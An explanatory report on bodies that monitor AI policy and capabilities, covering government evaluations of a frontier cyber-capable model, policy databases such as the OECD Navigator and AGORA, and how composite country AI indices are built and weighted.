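# Institutions that monitor AI policy and technical progress

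## What a monitoring body does and how it differs from a coordinating body

A monitoring body gathers and analyses information about artificial intelligence (AI), or what governments are doing about it, and reports its conclusions to decision-makers. It does not write or negotiate rules. Its staff may work for a ministry, a university or a private research organisation. Examples include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government unit that tests AI models, and Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field. A coordinating body brings governments or agencies together to align their actions, rules or norms. The Group of Seven large economies (G7) acts as a coordinating body when its ministers agree a joint position on AI.

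Three terms recur in these bodies' publications. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label as newer ones arrive. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. An indicator is a number used as a proxy for something that can't be observed directly. For instance, the number of AI papers from a country's universities can serve as an indicator of its research strength, although a country that publishes many papers may build very little.

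### The problem of late information

Governments tend to learn about new AI capabilities late, and often from the companies they may have to regulate. On 7 April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and restricted it to selected partners. Of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico heard from, only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. A month later the European Commission had held four or five meetings with the company without agreeing on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*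 (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency got a successor model, Mythos 5, only in September, three months after selected partners. By then a newer version existed, which the agency would not get, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

In that case officials at least knew that the model existed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without any official knowing. It proposes measures including mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. It also acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to turn a score into a level of risk, so someone competent would still need to interpret the companies' reports.

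Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic described the problem in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021). They wrote that governments use inflation figures to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but learn about AI by convening experts now and then, which is too slow. Facial recognition and deepfakes (convincing fake video) caught officials off guard even though researchers had worked on the underlying techniques for more than a decade, mostly in public.

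### Measurement and monitoring

One proposal is for governments to build standing capacity to measure and monitor AI. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring means repeating the measurement over time to detect change.

Facial recognition illustrates the difference between measuring and monitoring. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies and found that they performed unevenly across genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response. The following year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. A regulator could not tell from either measurement whether the products on sale two years later had improved, because vendors keep changing them as new data come in. Monitoring would mean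 repeating the same test on whatever products are currently on the market. Governments can also compare several series of results. If they see that AI tools for attacking computer systems are improving faster than tools for defending them, they can put money into defence.

Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments track both the AI systems already in use and the capabilities still in development. For systems in use, governments would test for bias and robustness (whether a system keeps working when conditions change), record concrete cases of harm, and measure adoption by sector. For capabilities, most of the data is public. Governments can count papers to see where researchers direct their attention, and use benchmark results to see where they make progress. Tracking research inputs, such as computing power, data, talent and funding, can sometimes give earlier warning than either measure.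 A field with many papers but little progress on its benchmarks may have hit an obstacle that needs targeted funding, while a field with fast progress and few papers may merit a larger budget.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test what an ordinary customer could buy, and they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work. This limit matters more now than it did in 2021, because a monitoring body that kept to it could not have examined Mythos Preview.

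They also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy AI whose harms fell on other people, and governments would have no tools to respond. The gap in knowledge between government and industry would widen until a deployment surprised policymakers and led to hurried, imprecise laws. Other interests would take over the measuring, most likely companies funding schemes that suited their commercial ends. These predictions are hard to score because governments did act. Britain, for example, built a testing institute. Where governments had no such capacity, policymakers were surprised roughly as predicted. There is less evidence of bad lawmaking. A Commission spokesman did use the Mythos affair to urge quick passage of a cybersecurity bill, but the Commission had already proposed it.

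Whittlestone and Clark warn that their own proposal could fail if a government funds a "measurement body" that never connects with the right departments and produces numbers that officials don't need for any decision. They suggest starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a policy need and to officials who want the answer. They would let outside researchers do some of the technical work but keep the objectives and core data under government control. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly rejects tracking technology for its own sake. What it calls capability intelligence would track, among other things, how long models can work on their own and how reliable they are in a given field, in order to notice when a new kind of harm or dependence becomes plausible.

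### Four roles for an AI institution

Whittlestone and Clark describe an activity without specifying what form the institution should take. Charlotte Stix, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, starts from the institution. Her paper *Foundations for the future* (2021) sets out four roles that a new government body for AI could take. A coordinator synchronises the efforts of others. An analyser draws new conclusions from qualitative and quantitative information. A developer turns conclusions into policy proposals that decision-makers are likely to adopt. An investigator checks whether companies, governments or other organisations obey existing rules and standards.

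A monitoring body is an analyser in this sense. It can map what governments are doing and find the gaps, as the European Commission did in 2021 when it reviewed which planned AI measures the EU still lacked. It can compile data on the technical landscape, as in Stix's example of the AI Index, and use those data to sketch where the technology is heading. It can also collate AI's risks and opportunities in particular sectors.

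Stix uses examples from the EU's AI Act to distinguish the roles. Under the act, outside bodies assess certain high-risk systems. If those assessments run slowly for one class of system, an analyser spots the delay and reports that there are too few assessors. A developer works out which institutions should fill the gap and how they can do so in time. An investigator checks that the existing assessors all keep to the same standard, and a coordinator gets the national authorities to share what they know.

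The categories overlap. Stix allows an analyser to issue recommendations, even binding ones, and an analyser that does so is hard to tell from a developer. The word "monitoring" is also ambiguous, because investigators monitor too. They watch particular actors for breaches of particular rules, sometimes with a legal power to demand internal documents. An analyser looks for changes in the technology or in policy, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong.

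### How the two kinds of body differ

The Mythos affair produced a typical output from each kind of body. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. Mythos also finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. In June, officials of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a three-page joint warning that AI would transform hacking within months. CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026) said the statement was light on details and mostly restated standard security advice. The statement adds almost no facts about the model,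 but it shows that five governments take the same view, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to spend money on security.

A coordinating body works for its members and, according to Stix, should have no political agenda of its own. A monitoring body's audience varies more. The European Parliament's Think Tank serves members of that parliament, while other analysers choose their own subjects and publish for anyone. Stix worries most about clients who also supply the data or word the question, since either can bias the result even if no one intends it.

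A coordinating body's influence comes from its members, who can carry out at home what they have agreed together. The efforts they choose to align also gain prominence over the ones they leave out. A monitoring body's influence depends instead on decision-makers adopting its work. Stix adds that the more readily they adopt it, the more the body's political and financial independence comes into question.

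Each new member slows a coordinating body, because the members must reach a common understanding before they can act. Countries left out risk living with choices that suit only the members. A monitoring body avoids most of these problems because it can produce a sound test result without any member states. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* how it checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos by collecting all the public evidence it could find. However, Stix warns that an institution in any of the four roles could crowd out the concerns of other regions if western actors dominate it. In a monitoring body, this would probably happen early, when it chooses what to measure.

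Coordination tends to fail when agreement is delayed or watered down. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of proposals for new international bodies, records the complaint that broad consensus-building yields only a lowest-common-denominator agreement. Stix adds that the efforts with the most resources can dominate any common position. Monitoring fails when the data are incomplete, when the question is too narrow, or when an accurate report reaches no one who can use it. Flawed monitoring can also be harder to detect, because anyone can read an empty communiqué, but a bad measurement may look sound until someone repeats it.

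### Whether the analyser is the more active role

Stix calls the analyser more active than the coordinator because the analyser supplies the information that shapes decisions, and so interferes more directly with policymaking.

In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published its findings within six days of Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, two ministers sent business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), which based its warning on the institute's tests and asked company boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting. Farrell (2026) judges in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that few governments have responded so fast to a development at the frontier. Coordination took longer. At their meeting in mid-June, G7 leaders said they would task finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing how frontier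 models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In October, the G7's digital ministers agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, Jiji Press (2026) reported in *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.

Stix is right about speed. But the ministers wrote that the steps they recommended were the same ones that guard against traditional cyber threats, so the institute's finding made old advice urgent without changing it.

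The letter also changed the finding slightly. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. The institute's February estimate was 4.7 months and covered only cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The ministers may have had a newer figure, but the difference is larger than it looks, because a doubling time of $d$ months multiplies a quantity by $2^{12/d}$ in a year. The yearly factor is 8 for four months, about 5.9 for 4.7 months, and about 2.8 for eight. The institute later found that two new models had substantially exceeded even the faster trend, but it could not say whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

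The institute also cannot order anyone to do anything. Farrell sees enforcement power as the step missing from the British response and thinks the EU could supply it. The institute's influence came partly from belonging to the department that Kendall heads, and an analyser further from power might have published the same numbers to less effect. Stix's claim that an analyser is more active than a coordinator also assumes a rather weak coordinator. Maas and Villalobos count the World Trade Organization among the bodies that coordinate policy, and some institutions in that class regulate a technology directly and require states to comply, which is at least as active as anything a monitoring body does. Her claim holds for forums that can only encourage their members, and there it means that the analyser is involved early in a decision that somebody else makes.

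### The same division in other proposals

Kemp, Cihon and colleagues (2019) had already proposed separate bodies for the two jobs in *UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*, a submission to a United Nations panel. A "Coordinator and Catalyser of International AI Law" would align existing work, such as that of the International Maritime Organisation and the Council of Europe, and promote treaties on neglected issues, as the UN Environment Programme had done for the ozone layer. An intergovernmental panel would measure and forecast the progress and effects of AI, and a third body would do research in the public interest. The intergovernmental panel would publish an assessment every three years, with quick reports on special issues in between. If cyber capabilities really double every 4.7 months, they would double more than seven times in three years, so the panel would have to rely heavily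 on the quick reports.

Maas and Villalobos sort 49 such proposals into seven models. The panel from the 2019 submission falls under scientific consensus-building, where institutions supply a base of knowledge and do not recommend policy. The coordinator from the same submission falls under coordination of policy and regulation. A third model, political consensus-building and norm-setting, includes the G7 among its examples. The general term "coordinating body" covers both the second and third models. The other four are enforcement, emergency response, joint research and the distribution of benefits.

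This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Matthijs Maas signed the 2019 submission and also co-wrote the review. The review also classifies Stix's imagined EU agency as coordination, although it describes the agency as analysing gaps and developing policies to fill them. In practice a single institution can hold several roles, and Stix sees advantages in this because it reduces handovers and the time lost in communication between organisations. Her main reservation is that a large institution may adapt slowly. Another reason to keep the functions separate is that a coordinating body needs all its members to keep participating, so it has a motive to soften a finding that embarrasses one of them.

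### One week, two bodies

A hypothetical case shows how monitoring and coordinating bodies divide the work. On a Monday, a company announces a model that solves 30 of the 50 tasks in a well-known cyber benchmark. The previous best model solved 15.

The monitoring body first checks whether the two scores are comparable. In the real tests of Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute found that performance kept rising as testers let the model process more text, up to their limit of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). So the staff rerun the older model with the newer model's token allowance, and it solves 21 tasks. Six of the fifteen extra tasks therefore come from the larger allowance and nine from the better model, which makes the improvement about 43% rather than a doubling.

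Even that is shaky with so few tasks. The gap between the models is now 18 percentage points. If the staff treat the tasks as a random sample and the two results as independent, the 95% interval for the gap is

$$0.18 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50} + \frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{50}}$$

or roughly −1 to +37 points. They cannot yet rule out that the models are equally good. They spend Wednesday and Thursday comparing the two models task by task and adding new tasks of similar difficulty, and they plot the result against earlier models to see whether it sits above the trend.

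On Friday they publish a short note with the corrected comparison, its margin of error, and the questions the test did not answer. The institute's evaluation of Mythos Preview is a good example to follow. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alerts, so the institute said it could not be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

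The coordinating body does no testing that week. On Monday its secretariat asks the member governments what they know and learns that two of them can use the model, while the rest have only the company's announcement. By Wednesday it is on a call with the national cyber agencies, pressing the two governments with access to share their results and asking whether all members could issue the same advice to hospitals and banks. One government wants the company to delay a wider release, but the government of the country where the company has its headquarters does not. By Friday the members have a date for ministers to meet and a draft of common advice, in which the paragraph about the release is unresolved. The secretariat has cut the word "doubled" from the draft because the monitoring body's note arrived in time. Without the note, the members would have spent the week negotiating over the company's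 own figure.

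## Mapping what governments do about AI

A policy database is a searchable collection of laws, strategies and programmes in which every item has labels from a fixed scheme. An official designing an AI course for civil servants can use it to find countries that already run one, and a researcher can count how many governments have passed binding rules.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, a database that relies on governments to report their own policies. The Emerging Technology Observatory, part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), maintains a database called AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, and its staff search for policy documents instead.

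### Deciding what counts and finding it

The AGORA database includes legal texts, standards and similar documents if they deal "directly and substantively" with how people develop, deploy or use AI, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. The word "directly" excludes most older law. For example, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 is out of scope, although it applies to an employer who screens applicants with software, but federal guidance on how the Act applies to discriminatory AI would be in scope. "Substantively" excludes bills that mention AI only in passing or in a preamble. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) explains that a text doesn't have to contain the phrase "artificial intelligence", so rules on self-driving cars can qualify. AGORA's team excludes most older law because there is no clear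 boundary around the older laws that bear on AI. As a result, a company can't learn from AGORA alone which laws govern its product.

The OECD's scope is wider. Of twenty entries on the Navigator's opening page in 2026, eleven described software for public bodies, such as a Turkish system that marks open-ended exam answers. The same page included Canada's national AI strategy and an ordinance from the Argentine municipality of Escobar. The database counts each of these as one initiative, so two "initiatives" may have little in common. Twenty entries are a small sample, and these were probably recent additions.

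AGORA's screeners search official sources such as Congress.gov, run saved queries on larger collections, and check other organisations' trackers, including the OECD's. A single screener decides whether a document is in scope and can consult colleagues in difficult cases. The screener then finds the official text, records its title and date, and divides it into segments, often along its existing sections. Some American laws, such as the annual National Defense Authorization Act, contain AI provisions scattered among many on other subjects. The screener makes a separate AGORA document from each distinct AI provision.

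### One entry in the Policy Navigator

The OECD gets most of its material from national contact points, the government representatives who answer its survey. They review, update and submit policies through an online form, as the OECD explains in its guidance. The Navigator has an entry about itself, listed under its other name, the Global AI Initiatives Navigator. According to the stamps on the entry, a national contact point added it on 9 July 2025 and an OECD analyst updated it on 25 December (OECD, 2025).

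New submissions appear on the site immediately. OECD analysts and the contact points check them afterwards, with the contact points validating them twice a year, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*. The entry on the Navigator was therefore public for five and a half months before the analyst's recorded update, though someone may have read it earlier and found nothing to change. It includes the claim that the database is "the most comprehensive of its kind", which nobody outside the OECD had to confirm. According to the entry for Consult, a British tool that analyses replies to public consultations, initial testing suggested it would be 400 times cheaper than existing methods. The OECD says it does not vet submissions for effectiveness.

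Each month the OECD copies Navigator records into a separate system, where language models summarise the documents and label them by policy area. In 2026 the Navigator held 2,297 initiatives and 1,091 documents from more than 80 jurisdictions. The OECD writes "jurisdictions and organisations" on the live site, so the number of countries may be lower. There are fewer than half as many documents as initiatives, so many entries must rely on the contributor's own summary.

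### Labels and agreement between coders

Labels let a user find, for instance, every document that requires someone to test an AI system. AGORA has 77 of them, which its team calls tags, in five groups:

- the risk factors that a document governs, such as bias
- the harms that its authors want to prevent
- the strategies they use, such as evaluation or disclosure
- the incentives for compliance, such as fines and subsidies
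- the sectors that the document addresses

A human annotator uses a codebook to decide which tags apply to each segment of the document, considering only text that has practical effect. A second annotator then reads the whole document and discusses any disagreements with the first. A language model drafts the summaries, and the team flags any draft that no human has reviewed.

To find out how far the tags depend on who assigns them, Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of annotators tag the same 21 documents. They report agreement as a Guilford's g of 91.4 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.83, with the second ranging from 0.43 to 1 across tags. These measures appear to be mislabeled, and 91.4% is probably the plain rate of agreement. Guilford's g equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of decisions on which the annotators agree, so a $p$ of 91.4% gives a g of 0.83. The lowest value fits the same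 pattern, because agreement on 15 of 21 documents, or 71.4%, gives a g of 0.43.

A plain rate looks better than it is when most answers are "no". The average AGORA document carried 10.2 of the 77 tags, or about 13%. Two people who handed out tags at random at that rate would agree on $0.13^2 + 0.87^2$, or about 77%, of their decisions. If the 21 test documents had the usual number of tags, the pairs achieved

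$$\frac{0.914 - 0.77}{1 - 0.77} \approx 0.63$$

of the possible improvement over chance. That is respectable for so many tags. But anyone who counts the documents under a single tag should first check how well coders agreed on it, since on the weakest they differed on 6 of the 21 documents. The test also didn't cover the screening decision, which one person makes.

AGORA opened in July 2024 with 168 fully annotated documents, 140 of which were US federal laws or regulations, or sections of them. It now has more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Expanded collaboration to boost critical AI governance data and tracking tool*, which also announces that teams from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Carnegie Mellon University will help widen coverage. The collection is still weighted towards the US. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which uses a language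 model to classify AGORA's documents, describes the collection as predominantly proposed US government documents in English, most of them federal. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns users not to draw broad conclusions about China or Britain from the few documents it has on them.

### Updating and retiring entries

AGORA's staff mark each document as proposed, enacted or defunct, so a defunct bill can stay in the collection under its new status. They aim to add US federal documents within a few months, but they don't follow bills in real time or keep successive drafts. They update the collection often and published version 1.30.0 of the *AGORA Dataset* (2026) in June.

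Relabelling policies can change how many are counted even when no government has acted. The consultancy Oxera (2026) uses Navigator data for its *AI Policy Map* of the European Economic Area and Britain. Its January 2026 edition added ten policies. Seven were new to the OECD's database, and the other three were already there but now met Oxera's criteria because their labels had changed. Oxera also removed three policies, from Denmark, the Netherlands and Latvia, because the OECD had reclassified them as "Other". They were the only policies on the map about documenting AI systems, so that category disappeared, which a reader comparing the two editions could have mistaken for deregulation.

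Oxera's staff also added policies that the Navigator lacked and replaced outdated titles and links. A careful user of the database still has to check for missing policies and outdated entries.

### Programmes without evaluations

Susan Ariel Aaronson used the OECD's entries to study whether governments check that their AI programmes work. Her paper, *Building Trust in AI* (2023), was written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. It covers the initiatives that 61 countries and the European Union had reported by 25 August 2022. She writes that 41 initiatives make up 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 800.

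Aaronson found that eleven countries and the EU supplied links to evaluations, but only Canada, Denmark and Norway supplied completed ones with a clear method. Canada supplied two, making a total of four such evaluations for about 800 initiatives.

Three of the four evaluations had little to do with AI. Canada's second evaluation concerned Genome Canada, which supports genomics research. Denmark's covered a general innovation fund, and Norway's examined the country's data protection authority in 2011. Only the evaluation of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy dealt with an AI programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which had received 125 million dollars to support the strategy, worked on that evaluation with the consultancy Accenture, so it was helping to assess its own work. The evaluators concluded, perhaps rightly, that Canada's AI centres had become a "coordinated and flourishing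 ecosystem".

A programme with no linked evaluation may still have been evaluated, because a contact point may have left the field empty. Governments under-report other things too. Only Argentina and Egypt listed their work on an AI ethics agreement at UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, although its member states adopted the text together in 2021. The true share of evaluated programmes is therefore probably higher than one in 200, but it would have to be many times higher for the entries to show which policies work.

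Aaronson also found faults that affect any count of initiatives. Argentina's national AI plan appeared twice, as did Germany's AI research centres. Poland had two entries for policies with the same name but different dates. One Portuguese programme to simplify administrative procedures had no visible connection with AI, and Italy listed a computing centre with a start date of 1969. Her 41 initiatives were those with "trust", "responsible", "inclusive" or "ethical" in the title, while the OECD sorted by theme and put 170 under values-based principles for trustworthy AI.

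### Regional imbalance and the share of binding rules

The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, built its own database to see whether AI policy was spreading in poorer countries. Its 2025 paper, *Governance Gaps*, analyses 734 policy instruments from 78 countries and regional organisations up to the end of 2024. Government agencies issued 68% of them, and companies, universities and charities issued others. The United States has 131 instruments, Britain 50 and Germany 33. Sub-Saharan Africa has 15 in total, compared with 299 for Europe and Central Asia.

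The gap has narrowed somewhat. The Global South, which the institute defines to include China and India, accounted for 20% of instruments in 2017 and 38% in 2024. The number from Sub-Saharan Africa remained small, rising from 3 in 2015–2019 to 12 in 2020–2024.

The institute classes only 24 of the 734 instruments as binding, 12 of them laws and 12 agreements. It gives their share as 4% because it adds two rounded figures, but the correct share is 3.3%. Most of the 24 were still proposals in January 2025. Only three comprehensive AI laws were in effect: the EU's AI Act, China's measures on generative AI, and a Peruvian law that mainly promotes the technology. Together they apply to 23% of the world's population, and about three quarters of those people live in China.

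Some of the regional imbalance comes from the sources. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy countries, supplied about 47% of the cases. The institute's researchers searched Google for further documents, using phrases such as a country's name followed by "AI policy", and an English search easily misses a strategy that exists only in Arabic or Portuguese. That bias alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 299 to 15, but it makes smaller differences between regions hard to trust. Changes from year to year are also hard to trust. The number of new instruments fell from 98 in 2023 to 77 in 2024, and the institute suspects that outdated databases contributed to the drop.

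The report's breakdown by income also contains an apparent error. It lists 105 instruments (14% of the total) for low-income countries and 3 for upper-middle-income countries. The two rows are almost certainly swapped, because China alone has 27 instruments and the World Bank classifies it as an upper-middle-income country.

### Why counts of AI laws differ

An analyst could count three AI laws or more than a thousand, depending on which reputable database they use.

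| Database | What one record is | Records | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI Policy Navigator | An initiative from a government or international organisation | 2,297 (2026) | Includes strategies, programmes and software tools |
| AGORA | A whole law or standard, or a distinct AI portion of a longer text | Over 1,000 (2026) | Mostly US proposals |
| Igarapé Institute's database | One instrument from a government, company or other organisation | 734 (end of 2024) | 12 laws, three of them comprehensive and in effect |

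Institutions can count the same act differently. If a US defence act contained five unrelated AI provisions, AGORA's screeners would split it into five documents. The OECD's Navigator would list it as one entry, provided that someone submitted it. The Igarapé Institute's researchers would leave that entry out, because they kept only OECD entries with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title.

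AGORA's total also includes bills that may never pass. The institute's figure of three covers only laws in effect, so it leaves out South Korea's AI Basic Act, which had passed parliament but was not due to take effect until 2026.

Even the figure of three depends on what counts as a law. The institute defines a law as a rule enacted by a legislative body, but China's measures came from government agencies. Oxera's scheme, taken from the OECD, classifies a binding text that a government authority issues without parliamentary approval as a regulation. On that reading, only two of the three are laws, and the share of the world's population they cover drops from 23% to about 6%.

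The growth of a database is also a poor measure of growth in policy. In January 2025, the Igarapé Institute described the OECD's collection as holding over 800 initiatives from 69 countries. The total for 2026 is nearly three times as large. Governments did adopt new policies in between, but the OECD also replaced the old database with what it calls a redesigned and expanded tool. OECD staff then searched for missing initiatives and uploaded them so that a new product would have enough examples.

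### Written rules and what happens afterwards

A record that a rule exists doesn't show whether anyone follows it. AGORA counts laws as "enacted" even if they have yet to take effect. Its annotators can tag a document that provides for fines, but the dataset has no field for whether a regulator has imposed one. The Navigator usually relies on governments to report that their own programmes are running. Aaronson found two entries for AI doctoral scholarships in Australia, with different end dates, and could find neither on the Australian government's list of AI programmes.

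A simple count also gives announcements the same weight as actions. The Igarapé Institute's 734 instruments include 108 national strategies and 81 voluntary commitments, and each counts as one, just as the AI Act does, whether or not it received any money or staff. To find out what each one led to, a monitoring body would have to collect budgets, inspection reports and court decisions, which these databases don't cover systematically.

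Arnold and colleagues note that AGORA also misses unwritten rules and informal practice because it contains only written documents. Users may therefore underrate places where officials govern mainly by those means. Language limits coverage too. AGORA's interface and most of its documents are in English, and Aaronson had to leave one evaluation unassessed because she couldn't translate it.

### Turning a database into advice

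To find what is missing from a list of existing policies, someone has to compare it with a list of what should be there. The European Commission had such a list when it reviewed the Coordinated Plan on AI in 2021, because the plan, which it had agreed with the member states in 2018, set out joint actions. The Commission could check where governments had followed up on those actions and propose new ones where they hadn't. A government can't easily dismiss a gap found this way as somebody else's priority, since it had signed up to the plan. The weakness is that the Commission was reviewing a plan it had helped to write.

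The OECD tries something similar in its AI Policy Toolkit, but with a questionnaire instead of an agreed plan. It released the Toolkit as a pilot in 2026 and designed it for all economies. A user picks a country and one or more of six policy areas, such as data governance or computing infrastructure, and answers questions about which measures exist. The Toolkit then lists the gaps and finds examples from other countries, starting with the user's own region. It shows up to three regional examples for each priority, or up to ten in the global view. The user can also ask questions about a document and see each answer next to the page it came from. In the OECD's illustration, a digital ministry finds that it has an AI strategy and a national AI body but no formal oversight and no AI training for public servants, then looks up how neighbouring countries set these up.

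Three language models assess whether each candidate document addresses the policy in question. If at least two classify it as relevant with enough confidence, the system accepts it automatically. If all three classify it as irrelevant, the system drops it. An OECD analyst decides the remaining cases, where the models disagree or their confidence is too low.

The value of three judges depends on how independent their mistakes are. Suppose that each wrongly accepts an irrelevant document 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two accept it is

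$$3(0.1)^2(0.9) + (0.1)^3 = 0.028$$

or about 3%. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 10%. All three models come from OpenAI, so some of their errors probably coincide, and analysts review only the disputed cases. The OECD has not yet calibrated the judges against a fixed set of human decisions, although it logs every case in which an analyst overrules them and plans to use those cases to adjust the system.

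Two choices in the questionnaire limit what it can find. "No" and "Don't know" are a single answer, so a ministry that hasn't asked its colleagues gets the same result as one that has no policy. The first version also leaves out any policy priority for which the OECD's collection has no relevant example. The OECD publishes a list of these priorities, but a user who relies on the questionnaire alone won't learn about measures that nobody has recorded yet, which may include the newest and most useful ones.

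Officials at the regional workshops asked for guidance rather than scores, and the OECD neither ranks nor endorses the examples. Ranking policies by effectiveness would be difficult anyway, given how few evaluations Aaronson found. The OECD does score countries in a separate product, the OECD.AI Index. Officials told the OECD that the hardest part was turning a strategy into concrete measures with limited staff and money. The OECD plans to help with factsheets on implementation but has not yet published them.

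So far the evidence about the Toolkit concerns its design. The OECD held four regional workshops and 14 interviews or written exchanges with officials and development agencies, only two of them in Europe. It did not formally test the whole system before release. The Toolkit's documentation gives no figures on how many governments have used it and no examples of a government changing a policy as a result.

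## Country indices and rankings

Composite indices are meant to show whether a country is ahead of its neighbours or behind them, which a policy database can't do. Each index gives a country a single score, calculated by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) traces the idea of such an index for AI to a 2017 paper by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who wanted a factual and objective record of the field. Several organisations now score countries, and the same country can rank first in one index and near the middle in another.

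### How to build a composite index

The makers first choose their indicators. Suppose that one of them is the number of notable AI models a country's developers released in a year. Stanford University's AI Index report counted 50 for the United States in 2025, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea, which put South Korea third in the world, according to The Korea Times (2026). Nobody can sensibly add a count of models to a percentage or a sum of money, so the makers rescale each indicator, often to a range from 0 to 1:

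$$\frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

Here $x$ is the country's own value, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of any country. If the lowest is zero, the United States gets 1, China 0.6 and South Korea 0.1. South Korea's score also depends on other countries' results. If American developers released 100 models the next year and Korean developers released 5 again, South Korea's score would drop to 0.05.

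The makers then weight the rescaled values and combine them. Take two invented countries with scores for research, infrastructure and governance, in that order. Country A has 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and country B has 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean puts A first:

$$A = \frac{0.9+0.8+0.3}{3} \approx 0.67 \qquad B = \frac{0.6+0.6+0.7}{3} \approx 0.63$$

The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the cube root, puts B first:

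$$A = \sqrt[3]{0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3} = 0.60 \qquad B = \sqrt[3]{0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The geometric mean penalises a weak dimension more than the arithmetic mean does. If country A's governance score fell to zero, its geometric mean would be zero however good its research, while its arithmetic mean would still be 0.57. Choosing between the two methods therefore means judging whether strengths make up for weaknesses. A company choosing where to open a laboratory may think they do, while a regulator may not.

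The choice of weights can also reverse the order. Under the arithmetic mean, if the other two dimensions are weighted equally, B overtakes A once governance counts for more than about 38% of the total, compared with 33% under equal weighting. One way to show how much the ranking depends on the weights is to try every possible set. If all sets are equally likely, A comes first in about 62% of them and B in 38%. Reporting these percentages is more informative than reporting only that A is first.

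Missing data create a similar problem. Suppose nobody has collected governance data for A. The index's makers could fill the gap with the average of A's other two scores, which would give A an overall arithmetic mean of 0.85. If they used the average for similar countries, say 0.5, A would score 0.73. If they entered zero, assuming that a government with something to report would have reported it, A would score 0.57 and fall behind B.

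Careful index makers repeat the calculation with different choices and check whether the ranking changes. InCiSE's *Sensitivity analysis* describes such tests for an index of national civil services. Its makers normally fill in missing data before rescaling. In three tests they rescaled first, each time with a different method, and in another they gave equal weight to all the metrics within an indicator. If a country moves five places in tests like these, a two-place lead is weak evidence that it performs better than the country behind it.

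### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD (2026) released its index on 19 February 2026 to track how far its members have carried out its Recommendation on AI, a set of principles that they adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024. The index combines 28 AI-specific indicators, as the foreword to the OECD technical paper explains. They fall into five components, which match the OECD recommendations to governments:

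- investing in AI research and development
- fostering an inclusive ecosystem for AI
- shaping the governance and policy environment
- building skills and preparing for changes in the labour market
- co-operating internationally

This makes the choice of dimensions better justified than in most indices, because the governments had already agreed to the list. But the other five of the Recommendation's ten principles, on matters such as fairness and transparency, have no component of their own. They concern how AI systems should behave, which is harder to measure than policies or spending. OECD's *AI Index*, an earlier description of the project, set out a broader index that would draw on all ten principles and cover AI's environmental impact.

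The technical paper explains how the staff filled in missing values and rescaled, weighted and combined the indicators. According to a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts (2026), the paper gives results for 2023 and 2024, comments on robustness and sensitivity tests, and finds large differences between countries and between components. The differences between components matter because the choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean most affects countries with uneven scores.

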